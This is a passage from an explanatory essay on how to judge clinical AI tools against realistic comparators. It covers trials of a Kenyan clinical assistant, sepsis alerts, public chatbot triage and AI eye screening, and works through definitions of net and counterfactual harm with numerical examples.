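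The difference comes from adjusting for the clinic and the clinician. The trial randomized clinicians, not patients, and the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic saw 23% of the AI group but only 9% of the comparison group, while the Pipeline clinic saw 2% of the AI group and 13% of the comparison group. If failures are more common at the clinics that saw more of the AI group, the raw totals make the AI look worse than it is.

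The example below shows how this can happen. Its totals of 102 and 94 failures come from the trial, but the other figures are invented, and it has only two kinds of clinic.

| Clinics | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| With sicker patients | 62 of 1,550 (4.0%) | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) |
| With healthier patients | 32 of 3,200 (1.0%) | 12 of 1,600 (0.75%) |
| All clinics | 94 of 4,750 (2.0%) | 102 of 4,600 (2.2%) |

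The AI reduces failures by a quarter in both kinds of clinic, yet the AI group has more failures overall because most of its patients went to the clinics with sicker people. This is called Simpson's paradox. The adjusted figure better estimates what would have happened without the AI because it compares patients with others at the same clinic, while the raw percentages partly reflect differences between neighborhoods.

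The trial didn't establish that the AI tool reduces treatment failures. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the data are compatible with anything from a large reduction in failures to a slight increase. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures and added that it wasn't statistically significant. The decrease appears only after adjustment, which a reader could easily miss. In absolute terms, Agweyu and colleagues estimate five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. They had designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, and detecting a smaller effect would require many more patients.

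The trial also can't show how the assistant compares with a physician. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the rich countries of the OECD, so a physician isn't a realistic alternative for most of Penda's patients. A clinic with weaker usual care is a more practical comparator. Agweyu and colleagues think the assistant might help more in such a clinic, because Penda's regular audits and feedback had left less to improve. It might also help less, since a clinic that lacks the drugs and tests the assistant recommends can't act on its advice.

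### Unsafe advice alongside similar outcomes

The trial's experts also reviewed 1,000 of the assistant's outputs, all linked to red warnings. They rated 31 somewhat unsafe or inappropriate and 11 clearly so, for a total of 4.2%. They rated about 92% definitely or mostly safe, and the rest neutral.

The experts compared each output with what they considered safe advice, so an unsafe output counts toward the 4.2% whether or not the clinician followed it. The trial compared patients' outcomes, so unsafe advice affected its result only if it led to a treatment failure that wouldn't have occurred otherwise. Clinicians fully followed the advice in about a fifth of the reviewed visits and ignored it in nearly a quarter. Good advice for other patients could also have offset the harm from bad advice. A regulator that required that fewer than 2% of outputs be unsafe would therefore reject the assistant,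 even though a clinic that looked only at treatment failures would find no reason to.

Agweyu and colleagues warn that the lack of a difference in outcomes "should not be interpreted as evidence of safety equivalence," because the trial was too small to detect rare harms and hadn't defined in advance how large a difference would be acceptable. Their abstract nevertheless describes the assistance as safe. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the comparison group died or were hospitalized. The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.30 to 1.94, so the trial can't rule out that the assistant nearly doubles the odds of death or hospitalization.

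Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's authors, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would require about 139,000 people. Enrolling that many at this trial's rate would take more than three years, and by then probably nobody would be using the same model.

### When clinicians follow bad advice

A study of an earlier version of the assistant shows in more detail what clinicians do with unsafe advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 visits to the same 16 clinics from July to September 2024. At that time the assistant gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button. The reviewers could see the clinician's notes from before the click, the advice, and the final notes.

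| Finding | Visits, out of 1,469 |
|---|---|
| Safety concern in the clinician's first notes | 547 (37%) |
| Risk in the first notes fully or partly removed after the advice | 118 (8.0%) |
| Potentially harmful advice from the AI | 115 (7.8%) |
| Harmful advice reflected in the final notes | 67 (4.6%) |

The assistant failed in 115 visits when judged against harmless advice, but it seems to have helped when compared with the clinicians' own first notes. It removed or reduced a risk in 118 visits, whereas its harmful advice entered the final notes in 67. Follow-up reviews found no patient harmed as a result.

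Clinicians seemed to follow harmful advice more often than helpful advice. The final notes reflected 58% of the harmful recommendations, but clinicians acted on only 22% of the opportunities to reduce a risk. This difference may be partly an artifact, because when the researchers rechecked the most serious cases, many involved the assistant endorsing a mistake the clinician had already made. Such a mistake would appear in the final notes even if the clinician had never read the advice. In these cases, the patient was no worse off than without the AI, but a competent colleague asked for a second opinion would have objected.

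The first notes don't quite represent usual care either. Without the assistant, some clinicians would have spotted their own mistakes before finishing the visit. Others may have written less carefully because they expected the software to check their work. The study had no comparison group suitable for measuring these effects. Clinicians also chose when to use the assistant, perhaps for their hardest cases.

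Some of the bad advice came from judging accurate information by the wrong standard. For instance, the assistant treated a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although that is normal in Nairobi, which is about 1,800 meters above sea level. A reviewer who used sea-level reference values would have marked that advice correct.

The 7.8% here and the 4.2% in the trial aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that the newer version is almost twice as safe. The trial's reviewers looked only at outputs connected with red warnings, while these reviewers looked at a sample of all visits in which a clinician had asked for a full consultation. The two panels also used different rating scales.

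### Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Hospitals used alerts before they used language models. The best-known disappointment among these alerts is the Epic Sepsis Model, which missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis in an outside test. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* gives its positive predictive value as 12%, so about seven of every eight alerts were false. Wong and colleagues, who published the test in 2021, also counted how many patients the alert caught that clinicians had missed. It identified 843 of 2,552 patients with sepsis, but clinicians had already given timely antibiotics to all but 183 of those 843.

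Those 183 patients are the most that the alert could have added to usual care. They are 7% of the patients with sepsis, and staff would have had to respond to alerts for 6,971 hospitalizations to reach them, or 38 for each of the 183. If the alert were compared with no monitoring at all, all 843 could be credited to it.

There is still little evidence on how alerts affect patients. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, found 11 studies of machine-learning alerts, only three of which looked beyond accuracy to care or outcomes in practice. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, describes two randomized studies that compared an alert with standard care.

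One study took place in the emergency department of a single hospital and included 598 patients with sepsis. For patients in the AI group, the system put a warning flag in the record and automatically messaged a pharmacist. Their median time from arrival to antibiotics was 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 under standard care, and they spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of the hospital, compared with 22.5. This is good evidence for the flag and the message together. A hospital where a pharmacist already watches for sepsis might gain less, because its existing care would be better than what the study's comparison group received.

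The other trial, at a large hospital in Thailand, analyzed 574 patients with sepsis. With the alert, 68.4% got antibiotics within an hour, compared with 60.1% without it. Within three hours, the figures were 94.5% and 89.0%. The median time to antibiotics fell by only four minutes, from 50 to 46, because most patients were already getting them quickly. If the health ministry had set a target of 90% within three hours, the hospital would have narrowly missed it without the alert and met it with the alert. A hospital that already treated 97% of patients in that time would gain little from the same software.

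The most impressive figure comes from a study with a weaker comparison. A system called TREWS monitored 590,736 patients at five US hospitals and identified 6,877 with sepsis before they received antibiotics. In-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians responded to the alert within three hours than when they didn't. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* calls this rare evidence that an alert can improve outcomes.

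But every one of those 6,877 patients had an alert, so the study compared alerts answered promptly with alerts that weren't, rather than with care without the software. Clinicians may be slowest to respond on understaffed wards, where more patients would die anyway. They may also be slow when a patient has several serious illnesses and the signs of sepsis are hard to interpret. And an unanswered alert could leave a patient worse off than no alert at all, if nurses assume that a doctor has seen it. The result supports answering alerts quickly in a hospital that has them, but it is weak evidence for a hospital deciding whether to install them.

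VITAL-MD, the South Korean cardiac arrest trial, should provide better evidence on alerts about other kinds of deterioration. It compares the software with the warning scores it replaces.

### The public with and without a chatbot

A patient who uses a chatbot at home has no clinician to ignore its bad advice or supply the details it needs. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in a study of 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant read one or two of ten scenarios written by doctors, then decided what kind of care to seek, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought might be responsible. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use either one of three chatbots or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most of the comparison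 group was a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's.

The participants weren't ill, so this wasn't fully live use. But the comparator was usual care for someone wondering whether to see a doctor, which few chatbot studies have included.

Working alone from the full text of the scenario, the chatbots named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right kind of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same chatbots named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right care in fewer than 44.2%. The comparison group chose the right care about as often as the chatbot users, but had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. At that ratio, if a third of chatbot users named one, about 47% of the comparison group would.

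Giving people the chatbot brought no benefit over what they already do, and may have left them knowing less about what was wrong. A developer who compared the chatbot's own answers with the public's would instead conclude that it could help them a great deal. Judged by the doctors' answers, most people in every group chose the wrong kind of care, with or without a chatbot.

The conversations show where information was lost between users and chatbots. In 16 of the 30 that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only about a third of them correct, and users were not very good at picking the right one. The chatbots were also sometimes inconsistent. When two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, the chatbot told one to seek emergency care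 and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues also replaced the human participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. A company that tested its chatbot only on simulated patients would therefore overestimate how much it helps.

The participants used models from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. People in Britain can look up symptoms on a reliable public website, but the comparator could be weaker elsewhere. Someone whose language has no such site might do better with even a mediocre chatbot.

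### ChatGPT Health and the missing comparison group

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives the public advice about symptoms and how urgently to seek care. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 60 cases and ran each in 16 versions, varying details such as the patient's race and sex, giving 960 responses. Three physicians had already agreed on how urgent each case was.

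For the clear emergencies, ChatGPT Health recommended waiting 24 to 48 hours in 33 of 64 responses, or 52%. It also recommended seeing a doctor in 65% of responses about problems that could have been managed at home. The 52% figure made headlines, but it comes from only four cases of two illnesses, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. In a separate test of strokes, severe allergic reactions and other textbook emergencies, all 128 responses were correct.

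The study judged the advice against a fixed reference, the physicians' ratings, and nobody in it answered the same cases without ChatGPT Health. It can therefore show that the advice was wrong, but not that it left anyone worse off than they would have been. In the asthma cases, the system sent about 12 of every 100 patients to the emergency department. Suppose real patients followed its advice exactly. If only five of every 100 would have gone without it, seven more would get emergency care because of it. If 40 would have gone, 28 would stay home because of it, even though the error rate would be the same.

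One survey hints at what the users might have done. According to *CARE-Bench* (2026), which describes a new test of chatbot triage, 41% of Americans who use AI for health information said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. At least some of them would presumably have gone if the chatbot hadn't reassured them. But in Bean and colleagues' study, people who used their normal methods also tended to underestimate how urgent a problem was. We can't tell from either finding what someone with a worsening asthma attack would do.

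The same gap affects another of the test's findings. When a case mentioned that a friend or relative had played down the symptoms or raised a false alarm, ChatGPT Health changed its advice more often in borderline cases (13.3% of responses instead of 3.3%). That is a weakness compared with a doctor who can set aside that opinion. But the friend or relative would also influence a patient who had no chatbot, perhaps more strongly.

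The researchers could have included a comparison group by giving the same cases to members of the public, as Bean and colleagues did, and letting half of them use ChatGPT Health. Participants imagining an asthma attack may decide differently from people having one, but that limitation would apply to both groups.

### How the answer format changes the error rate

Even the comparison with physicians' ratings may be less reliable than it looks. Ramaswamy and colleagues told ChatGPT Health to choose one of four levels of urgency. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave one version of each of the 60 cases to six other models and varied how the models had to answer. The results for the four emergency cases were as follows:

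| Format | Emergencies rated less urgent than they were |
|---|---|
| Original wording, one of four levels | 17% |
| Reworded as a patient might write it, one of four levels | 21% |
| Reworded as a patient might write it, answer in free text | 50% |

The models didn't necessarily give worse advice in free text. Each free-text answer graded as a failure told the patient to get care the same day. The grading scale had no same-day level, so the graders had to choose between "within 24 to 48 hours" and "emergency department now," and they chose the first. Many answers also told the patient to go to the emergency department if a particular sign appeared, but a grader looking for one recommendation can't give credit for that.

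An experiment on a different asthma case found the opposite effect. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 answers when it had to choose a lettered option and in all 25 when it could write freely.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't test ChatGPT Health itself, so they haven't shown that its 52% was wrong. But they show that a fixed reference needs a defensible way to convert advice into a score. A physician who reviewed 15 of the disputed answers put only six of the cases within the urgency range that the original researchers considered acceptable, so part of the disagreement was about medicine rather than format. Some of these problems, including the missing level, would also have affected a comparison group that answered in the same format.

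Newer chatbots have done better on other cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that ChatGPT-5.5 underrated the urgency of breathing problems in 4.7% of its responses, compared with 9.3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 13.3% for Grok 4.1. For high-risk problems, the figures were 8%, 16% and 22%. These results are a reason to prefer ChatGPT-5.5 to the other two, but someone deciding between a chatbot and a telephone nurse would also need to know how often the nurse underrates the same problems.

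### Eye exams that patients never get

Autonomous screening for diabetic retinopathy is the clearest example of why the comparator matters, because the usual alternative is a referral that many patients don't follow up. ACCESS, a randomized trial published by Wolf and colleagues in 2024, enrolled 164 young Americans with diabetes. Half got an eye exam from an autonomous AI system during a visit to their diabetes clinic. The others got a referral to an eye doctor and education about why the exam mattered. Within six months, everyone in the AI group had completed an exam, compared with 22% of the referral group.

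The trial measured who got examined, not how many cases of retinopathy each approach found. For a rough estimate of cases found, suppose 100 patients have retinopathy, an eye doctor finds 95% of the cases he examines, and the AI finds 87%, as it did in the pivotal trial in adults.

| Comparator | Cases found with the comparator | Cases found with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Eye doctor, if every patient attends | 95 | 87 |
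| Eye doctor, if 22% of patients attend | 21 | 87 |
| No exam | 0 | 87 |

The AI misses eight more cases than an eye doctor who sees every patient, but finds 66 more than the existing referral system. At these rates, referral would find more cases than the AI only if at least 92% of patients went to the eye doctor.

Patients with a positive AI result still have to see an eye doctor to be treated. In ACCESS, 16 of the 25 young people with an abnormal result did. If the same 64% did so here, about 56 of the 87 would see an eye doctor. That is still well above 21, but nearly a third of the patients with retinopathy would know they had the disease and not yet be getting care.

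A clinic could also improve its referrals. If booking appointments and paying for transport got 70% of patients to an eye doctor, the doctor would find about 66 cases, and all 66 patients would already be seeing someone who could arrange treatment. By that measure, better referrals would do more than the AI, which reached 56. ACCESS compared the AI with a referral and some education, so it can't show whether a clinic with money for only one improvement should choose the AI or more help with referrals.

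## Average results and harm to individual patients

A clinic that switches from referrals to the AI eye exam would find 87 of every 100 patients with retinopathy instead of 21, according to the estimate based on ACCESS. But the AI would probably miss about three of the 21 patients whom referrals would have found, and those three may lose their sight because of the switch.

Whether the switch is harmful depends on how the assessor counts harm. Patients do better on average than under the comparator, so the switch causes no net harm. But three people do worse than they would have done, and an assessor who counts patient by patient would call this counterfactual harm. Some researchers think an assessment should count those three separately. Others reply that usually nobody can know how many such patients there are, and that trying to protect them can cause more deaths than it prevents.

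### Two definitions

Both kinds of harm can be written in terms of utility, a number for how good an outcome is for the patient. Let a be care with the AI and d the comparator. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, use the term "interventionist harm" for what is here called net harm. It exists when

E[U | a] < E[U | d]

where U is utility and E is the average over patients.

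Richens and colleagues start from the philosophical idea that an action harms people who would have been better off without it. For a patient in circumstances x who received a and had outcome y, they define counterfactual harm as

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(d, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

The sum covers every outcome y* the patient might have had under the comparator, each weighted by its probability given what actually happened. The "max" turns negative numbers into zero, so an outcome adds to the harm only if it would have been better than the actual one. The formula for benefit, b, is the same with the two utilities swapped.

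Suppose an AI misses a patient's illness and her outcome has a utility of 4. With a doctor, she would have had a 70% chance of an outcome worth 9 and a 30% chance of one worth 2. The harm is 0.7 × 5 = 3.5, and the benefit is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. Benefit minus harm is −2.9, which is also the difference between her actual utility of 4 and the 6.9 she could have expected with the doctor. Richens and colleagues prove that this holds in general:

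E[U | a] − E[U | d] = E[b] − E[h]

If a tool adds equal amounts of harm and benefit, the average result stays the same. A tool that makes no patient worse off can therefore have the same average result as one that harms many patients and helps a slightly larger number.

Richens and colleagues illustrate this with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction.

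| Out of 100 patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recover | 80 | 80 |
| Recover, but would have died untreated | 30 | 40 |
| Die, but would have recovered untreated | 0 | 10 |
| Net gain over no treatment | 30 | 30 |

Everyone who dies after treatment 1 would have died without it, so its expected harm is 0. If the allergy is unrelated to a patient's ability to fight the disease, half of the 20 patients killed by treatment 2 would have recovered without treatment, so its expected harm is 0.1. Richens and colleagues argue that doctors systematically favor treatment 1, although both treatments have the same recovery rate.

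Treatment 1 is harmless only compared with no treatment. Of every 100 patients who receive it, 20 die, and treatment 2 would have saved 16 (80%) of them. The other 80 recover, but treatment 2 would have killed 16 of them. Each treatment therefore harms 16 of every 100 patients compared with the other.

### How many patients a better AI newly fails

Suppose 1,000 patients have a disease, and clinicians would miss 80 of them while an AI would miss 50. Let m be the number whom both would miss. If the AI replaces the clinicians, it misses 50 − m patients whom the clinicians would have found, and finds 80 − m whom they would have missed. The net gain is (80 − m) − (50 − m) = 30 patients, whatever m is. But m can be anything from 0 to 50, so the number of patients whom the AI misses and the clinicians would have found can also be anything from 0 to 50.

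| Patients both would miss | Newly failed by the AI | Newly helped by the AI | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 25 | 25 | 55 | 30 |
| 4 | 46 | 76 | 30 |
| 0 | 50 | 80 | 30 |

In the top row, the AI finds everyone the clinicians would have found and 30 more, so nobody has grounds to object. In the bottom row, every patient the AI misses would have been better off with a clinician. In the third row, the AI's misses are unrelated to the clinicians', so it misses 5% of the 80 patients the clinicians would have found and 5% of everyone else.

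A randomized trial can't show which row is right. It could assign 1,000 patients to the AI and 1,000 similar patients to clinicians, and count 50 misses in one group and 80 in the other. But no patient is in both groups, so the trial provides no information about m. Enrolling more patients would make both counts more precise but wouldn't narrow the range for m. In the MASAI trial, 82 women in the AI group had interval cancers. Even ignoring chance, anywhere from none to all of them might have avoided an interval cancer if two radiologists had read their mammograms.

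Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, gives a general formula for such ranges. When the outcome is either good or bad, the share of patients harmed by a change is at least the fall in the share with good outcomes, or zero if there is no fall. It is at most the smaller of the share who do well under the old option and the share who do badly under the new one. Here those two shares are 92% and 5%, so the AI newly fails at most 5% of patients, or 50. The exact number is known only in extreme cases, such as when one option always succeeds. If half of all people do well under each option, the change may affect nobody, or it may help half and harm the other half. Kallus therefore thinks that a change with no average effect "cannot in earnest be called 'harmless.'"

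### When both read the same scans

A radiologist and an AI can both read the same scan, so their results can be compared for each patient, which is harder to do with treatments. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors*, a South Korean study, compared them on mammograms from 454 cases in which a woman who had already had breast cancer developed it in the other breast. The AI detected 271 of the cancers and radiologists had detected 243, but the paired readings show that the AI missed 38 cancers that the radiologists found. From the totals alone, that number could have been anywhere from 0 to 183.

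| | Radiologists found it | Radiologists missed it |
|---|---|---|
| AI found it | 205 | 66 |
| AI missed it | 38 | 145 |

Replacing the radiologists might have harmed fewer than 38 women. Korean clinics commonly do an ultrasound at the same time as the mammogram, and doctors used ultrasound, MRI or other means to find the 211 cancers that radiologists missed on mammograms. They might have found many of the 38 women's cancers the same way. For other women, a delay of some months might have made no difference to survival. Paired readings show how far the diagnoses overlap but not how far the outcomes would, because each woman receives only one course of care. According to the study, the clinical impact of the AI's higher detection rate can't be assessed.

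Some of the 38 may also reflect chance more than any weakness of the AI. In the earlier example of two radiologists, each misses 10% of cancers and both miss the same 4%. If one takes over the other's shift, she newly fails 60 of every 1,000 patients with cancer and newly helps another 60. Few people would say that the shift change harmed 60 patients. A hospital worried about the patients an AI newly fails should therefore find out how many a second radiologist would newly fail.

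### Should harm count for more than benefit?

People who want to count harm separately usually also want to give it extra weight. Richens and colleagues propose choosing the option with the highest average value of U − λh, where U is utility, h is harm and λ is the extra weight given to harm. They apply this to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic, using a model based on randomized trials. With λ at 100, the best dose falls from 19.3 to 17.3 mg a day. A lower dose could reduce harm by 90% while giving up only 2% of the average improvement in symptoms. This is a good argument for at least looking at harm separately, because accepting a slightly worse average result can sometimes prevent a lot of harm.

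The loss is more serious when the outcome is death. Suppose a weaker version of treatment 1 harms nobody, but only 75% of patients recover. With λ at 1, treatment 2 scores 80 − 10 = 70, so the weaker drug is chosen with a score of 75, and five more of every 100 patients die. Sarvet and Stensrud write that when policymakers optimize this kind of utility, "in general, more people will die." Those who favor the extra weight can reply that a death caused by treatment is worse than one caused by disease. But nobody can tell afterward which deaths the treatment caused, so nobody can evaluate the policy by observing its results.

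The difficulty also affects the AI that misses 50 patients instead of 80. Suppose a regulator gives each newly failed patient twice the weight of a newly helped one. The same trial results could then lead it to approve or reject the AI, depending on how many patients would be missed with or without the AI. If there are 25 such patients, the AI helps 55 and fails 25, which counts as 50, so the regulator approves it. If there are none, the AI helps 80 and fails 50, which counts as 100, so the regulator rejects it and 30 more patients go undiagnosed.

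The extra weight also favors whatever is already in place. If the AI is already in use, and it and clinicians never miss the same patient, returning to clinicians would help 50 patients the AI misses but fail 80 it catches, so the regulator would reject that change too.

Sarvet and Stensrud don't endorse either approach. They point out that when trials find two treatments equally good on average, doctors can properly use either, even though some patients would have done better on the other. In a later reply to critics, *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024), they argue that both approaches lead to the same decisions in uncontroversial settings. If an outcome is either good or bad and harm gets no extra weight, the average improves exactly when more patients gain than lose.

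### Three tuberculosis treatments that go in a circle

When there are more than two outcomes, the two approaches can give different results even without extra weight. Sawant and Stensrud (2026), in *Counterfactual harm: a counter-argument*, show this with an invented example about latent tuberculosis, an infection that isn't yet causing illness. They rank six outcomes and give them 1 to 6 points. The table shows what happens to six typical patients under each option.

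| Outcome | Points | No treatment | Strong drugs | Weak drugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death within a year | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tuberculosis resistant to strong drugs | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Tuberculosis resistant to weak drugs | 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Latent tuberculosis | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Cure with side effects | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Cure without side effects | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average points | | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

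One trial compares strong drugs with no treatment. Strong drugs cure three patients, who do better than they could have untreated. The other three get highly resistant tuberculosis, which is worse than the latent form but better than death. At most one of those three would have died untreated, so strong drugs leave three or four patients better off and two or three worse off.

A second trial compares weak drugs with strong ones. On strong drugs, three patients would have had highly resistant tuberculosis and the other three would have been cured with side effects. The first three all do better on weak drugs. The other three do worse, except that one of them may be the one patient whom weak drugs cure completely. Again, three or four patients are better off and two or three are worse off.

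If a health service changes treatment whenever at least as many patients gain as lose, it will move from no treatment to strong drugs and then to weak ones. But weak drugs leave five patients with resistant tuberculosis, at least four of whom would have had only the latent form if untreated. Each change meets this rule, but together they leave most patients worse off than no treatment would have, with four or five worse off and one or two better off.

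| Change | Better off, out of 6 | Worse off, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment to strong drugs | 3–4 | 2–3 |
| Strong drugs to weak drugs | 3–4 | 2–3 |
| No treatment to weak drugs | 1–2 | 4–5 |

The circle arises because this method counts a patient who escapes death the same as one who escapes side effects. Comparing average utilities can't produce a circle, since each option has a single score. Here all three options score 3.5, so none causes net harm compared with another.

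The example is a weaker objection to Richens and colleagues' formula, which measures how much worse off each patient is instead of only counting the patients who are worse off. The three averages are equal, so expected benefit equals expected harm in every comparison. Unless harm is given extra weight, the formula gives no reason to prefer any of the options.

The same thing could happen with clinical AI if each study used a different comparator. A hospital might compare its first AI tool with unaided clinicians, and its second tool with the first. If both studies reported only how many patients did better or worse, both tools could pass even though most patients would do better with unaided clinicians than with the second tool. This could happen even in large studies, unlike the gradual losses possible in a chain of FDA predicates. To prevent it, researchers could report how many patients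 had each outcome, so that others could compare any tool with the original care. The problem doesn't arise if the only outcomes are a found and a missed diagnosis.

Net harm also has a weakness, because it depends on the utilities. Sawant and Stensrud keep the ranking of the six outcomes but change the distances between their utilities.

| Utilities, from worst outcome to best | No treatment | Strong drugs | Weak drugs |
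|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 0, 3, 4, 5, 9, 10 | 4.2 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| 0, 1, 5, 8, 9, 10 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 5.8 |

Strong drugs rank best on the second scale and worst on the third. An assessor should therefore choose the utilities, preferably with patients, before seeing any results, as with the default.

### Groups that lose while the average improves

Net harm across all patients also doesn't show which patients are worse off. For example, the 1,000 patients in the earlier example might include 200 younger people, and the AI might have been trained mostly on older patients' records.

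| Group | Missed by clinicians | Missed by the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 800 older patients | 70 | 20 |
| 200 younger patients | 10 | 30 |
| Everyone | 80 | 50 |

The AI misses 20 more younger patients than the clinicians do, so it must miss at least 20 people whom the clinicians would have caught. This narrows the possible number of such people from 0–50 to 20–50. Kallus shows that information about patients tightens the range in this way. *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) proves that splitting patients into two groups, if they are the right two, is enough to get the best possible value for either end of the range.

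If the hospital uses this information to assign the AI to older patients and clinicians to younger ones, it misses 30 patients in all, instead of 50 with the AI alone. People on both sides of the dispute should agree that the AI harms younger patients even though it improves the overall average. Sarvet and Stensrud define net harm for patients who share known characteristics, so the harm to younger patients meets their definition.

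Plenty of evidence shows that AI works less well for some groups. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a review, reports repeated findings that chest X-ray systems underdiagnose some groups more than others, with larger gaps for some combinations of characteristics, such as being both Black and female. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, a review of 18 studies, found good accuracy overall (AUC of about 0.88), but accuracy tended to be lower on darker skin and fell substantially in community clinics and on smartphone pictures.

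A gap in an AI's accuracy between groups doesn't show that either group is worse off than without the AI. Suppose an AI finds 90% of melanomas on light skin and 75% on dark skin. If local doctors find 80% and 65%, both groups gain equally from the AI. If the doctors find 80% on both, the AI misses five more of every 100 melanomas on dark skin than they do, though the average across all patients may still rise. The gap in the AI's results is the same in both cases, so studies of bias need to report clinicians' accuracy for each group as well as the AI's.

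### Limiting harm from decision support

AI that assists clinicians can harm a patient by leading a doctor away from a correct diagnosis. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) proposes a way to limit how often this happens. The systems it covers offer a short list of possible answers, and the person has to choose from it. A doctor reading a chest X-ray might have to choose between edema and effusion when the patient has fibrosis, which she would have recognized on her own.

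Researchers can use the method before anyone deploys the system. They collect cases that people have already judged unaided and run the software on them. They count a harm whenever the person was right and the software's list leaves out the right answer. They then lengthen the lists until (k + 1)/(n + 1) is no higher than the chosen limit, where n is the number of test cases and k is the number of harms. With 199 cases and a limit of 5%, at most nine harms are allowed.

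This count is accurate only if anyone who picks the right answer from a longer list would also pick it from a shorter list that still includes it. This assumption seems reasonable, but nobody can test it, because it concerns what the same person would have done with two different lists. Straitouri and colleagues also offer a weaker assumption that researchers can test, but it gives only a range for the harm, which they found was often wide.

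The method was tested on distorted pictures of everyday objects, not on medical images. Every system that shortened the list caused some harm, and limiting that harm to 1% ruled out the settings that made people most accurate on average. A hospital would have to decide how many extra correct diagnoses it would give up to keep the system from misleading its doctors. The method also treats all mistakes as equally harmful, so the hospital would need to adapt it before using it for both rashes and melanomas.

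Doctors can usually ignore an AI's suggestion, but they may still follow a bad one. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, primary care physicians and medical students diagnosed ear problems from 21 images, with and without made-up suggestions presented as an AI's. The suggestions were wrong for three images. Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 75%, but the accuracy gap between images with correct suggestions and those with wrong ones widened. This doesn't prove that anyone was misled, because the gap would also widen if accuracy improved on the 18 images with correct suggestions and stayed the same on the other three. To measure harm, researchers would need to count the correct answers that people abandoned after seeing a wrong suggestion.

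### Reviewing the patients a tool would have failed

Trials can't identify the patients who would have done better without a tool, so some hospitals may want experts to examine likely cases one by one. Schinkel, Reijers and colleagues (2026), in *A protocol for retrospective evaluation of potential patient-level harms*, describe how they will do this for an AI tool that predicts the results of blood cultures, which are tests for bacteria in the blood. If the tool estimates that the chance of a positive result is below 5%, it recommends that emergency doctors skip the test.

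The researchers will run the tool on the records of adults who visited the emergency department of a Dutch teaching hospital between January 2018 and July 2023. They will select patients whose culture was positive even though the tool would have advised against taking one. They will exclude contaminated samples and patients for whom doctors wouldn't use the tool, such as those with a suspected infection of the heart's lining. About 11% of cultures are truly positive, and the tool detected more than 95% of those in earlier tests, so the researchers expect to review about 0.6% of cases.

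Two reviewers will consider what would probably have happened to each patient without the culture. They will answer nine questions, including whether the patient would have received the wrong antibiotic, stopped treatment too early, had needless invasive tests or gone home when she should have stayed. If the reviewers disagree strongly, two other specialists will decide. The hospital will use the results to decide whether the tool is safe enough to introduce.

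The review could find that most of the missed cultures wouldn't have changed anyone's treatment, or that missing a few of them would have led to deaths. Sensitivity alone can't distinguish between these possibilities. But Schinkel and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers elsewhere might judge the same cases differently, and that the review can't establish what would have happened. The review also leaves out patients who would benefit from skipping the test, such as those who would otherwise get antibiotics because of a contaminated sample. It therefore estimates E[h] without E[b], so the hospital could reject a tool that does more good than harm. A randomized non-inferiority trial of the same tool is designed to measure the average effect, but it can't show which patients would have done better with a culture.

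## How adopting AI changes the comparator

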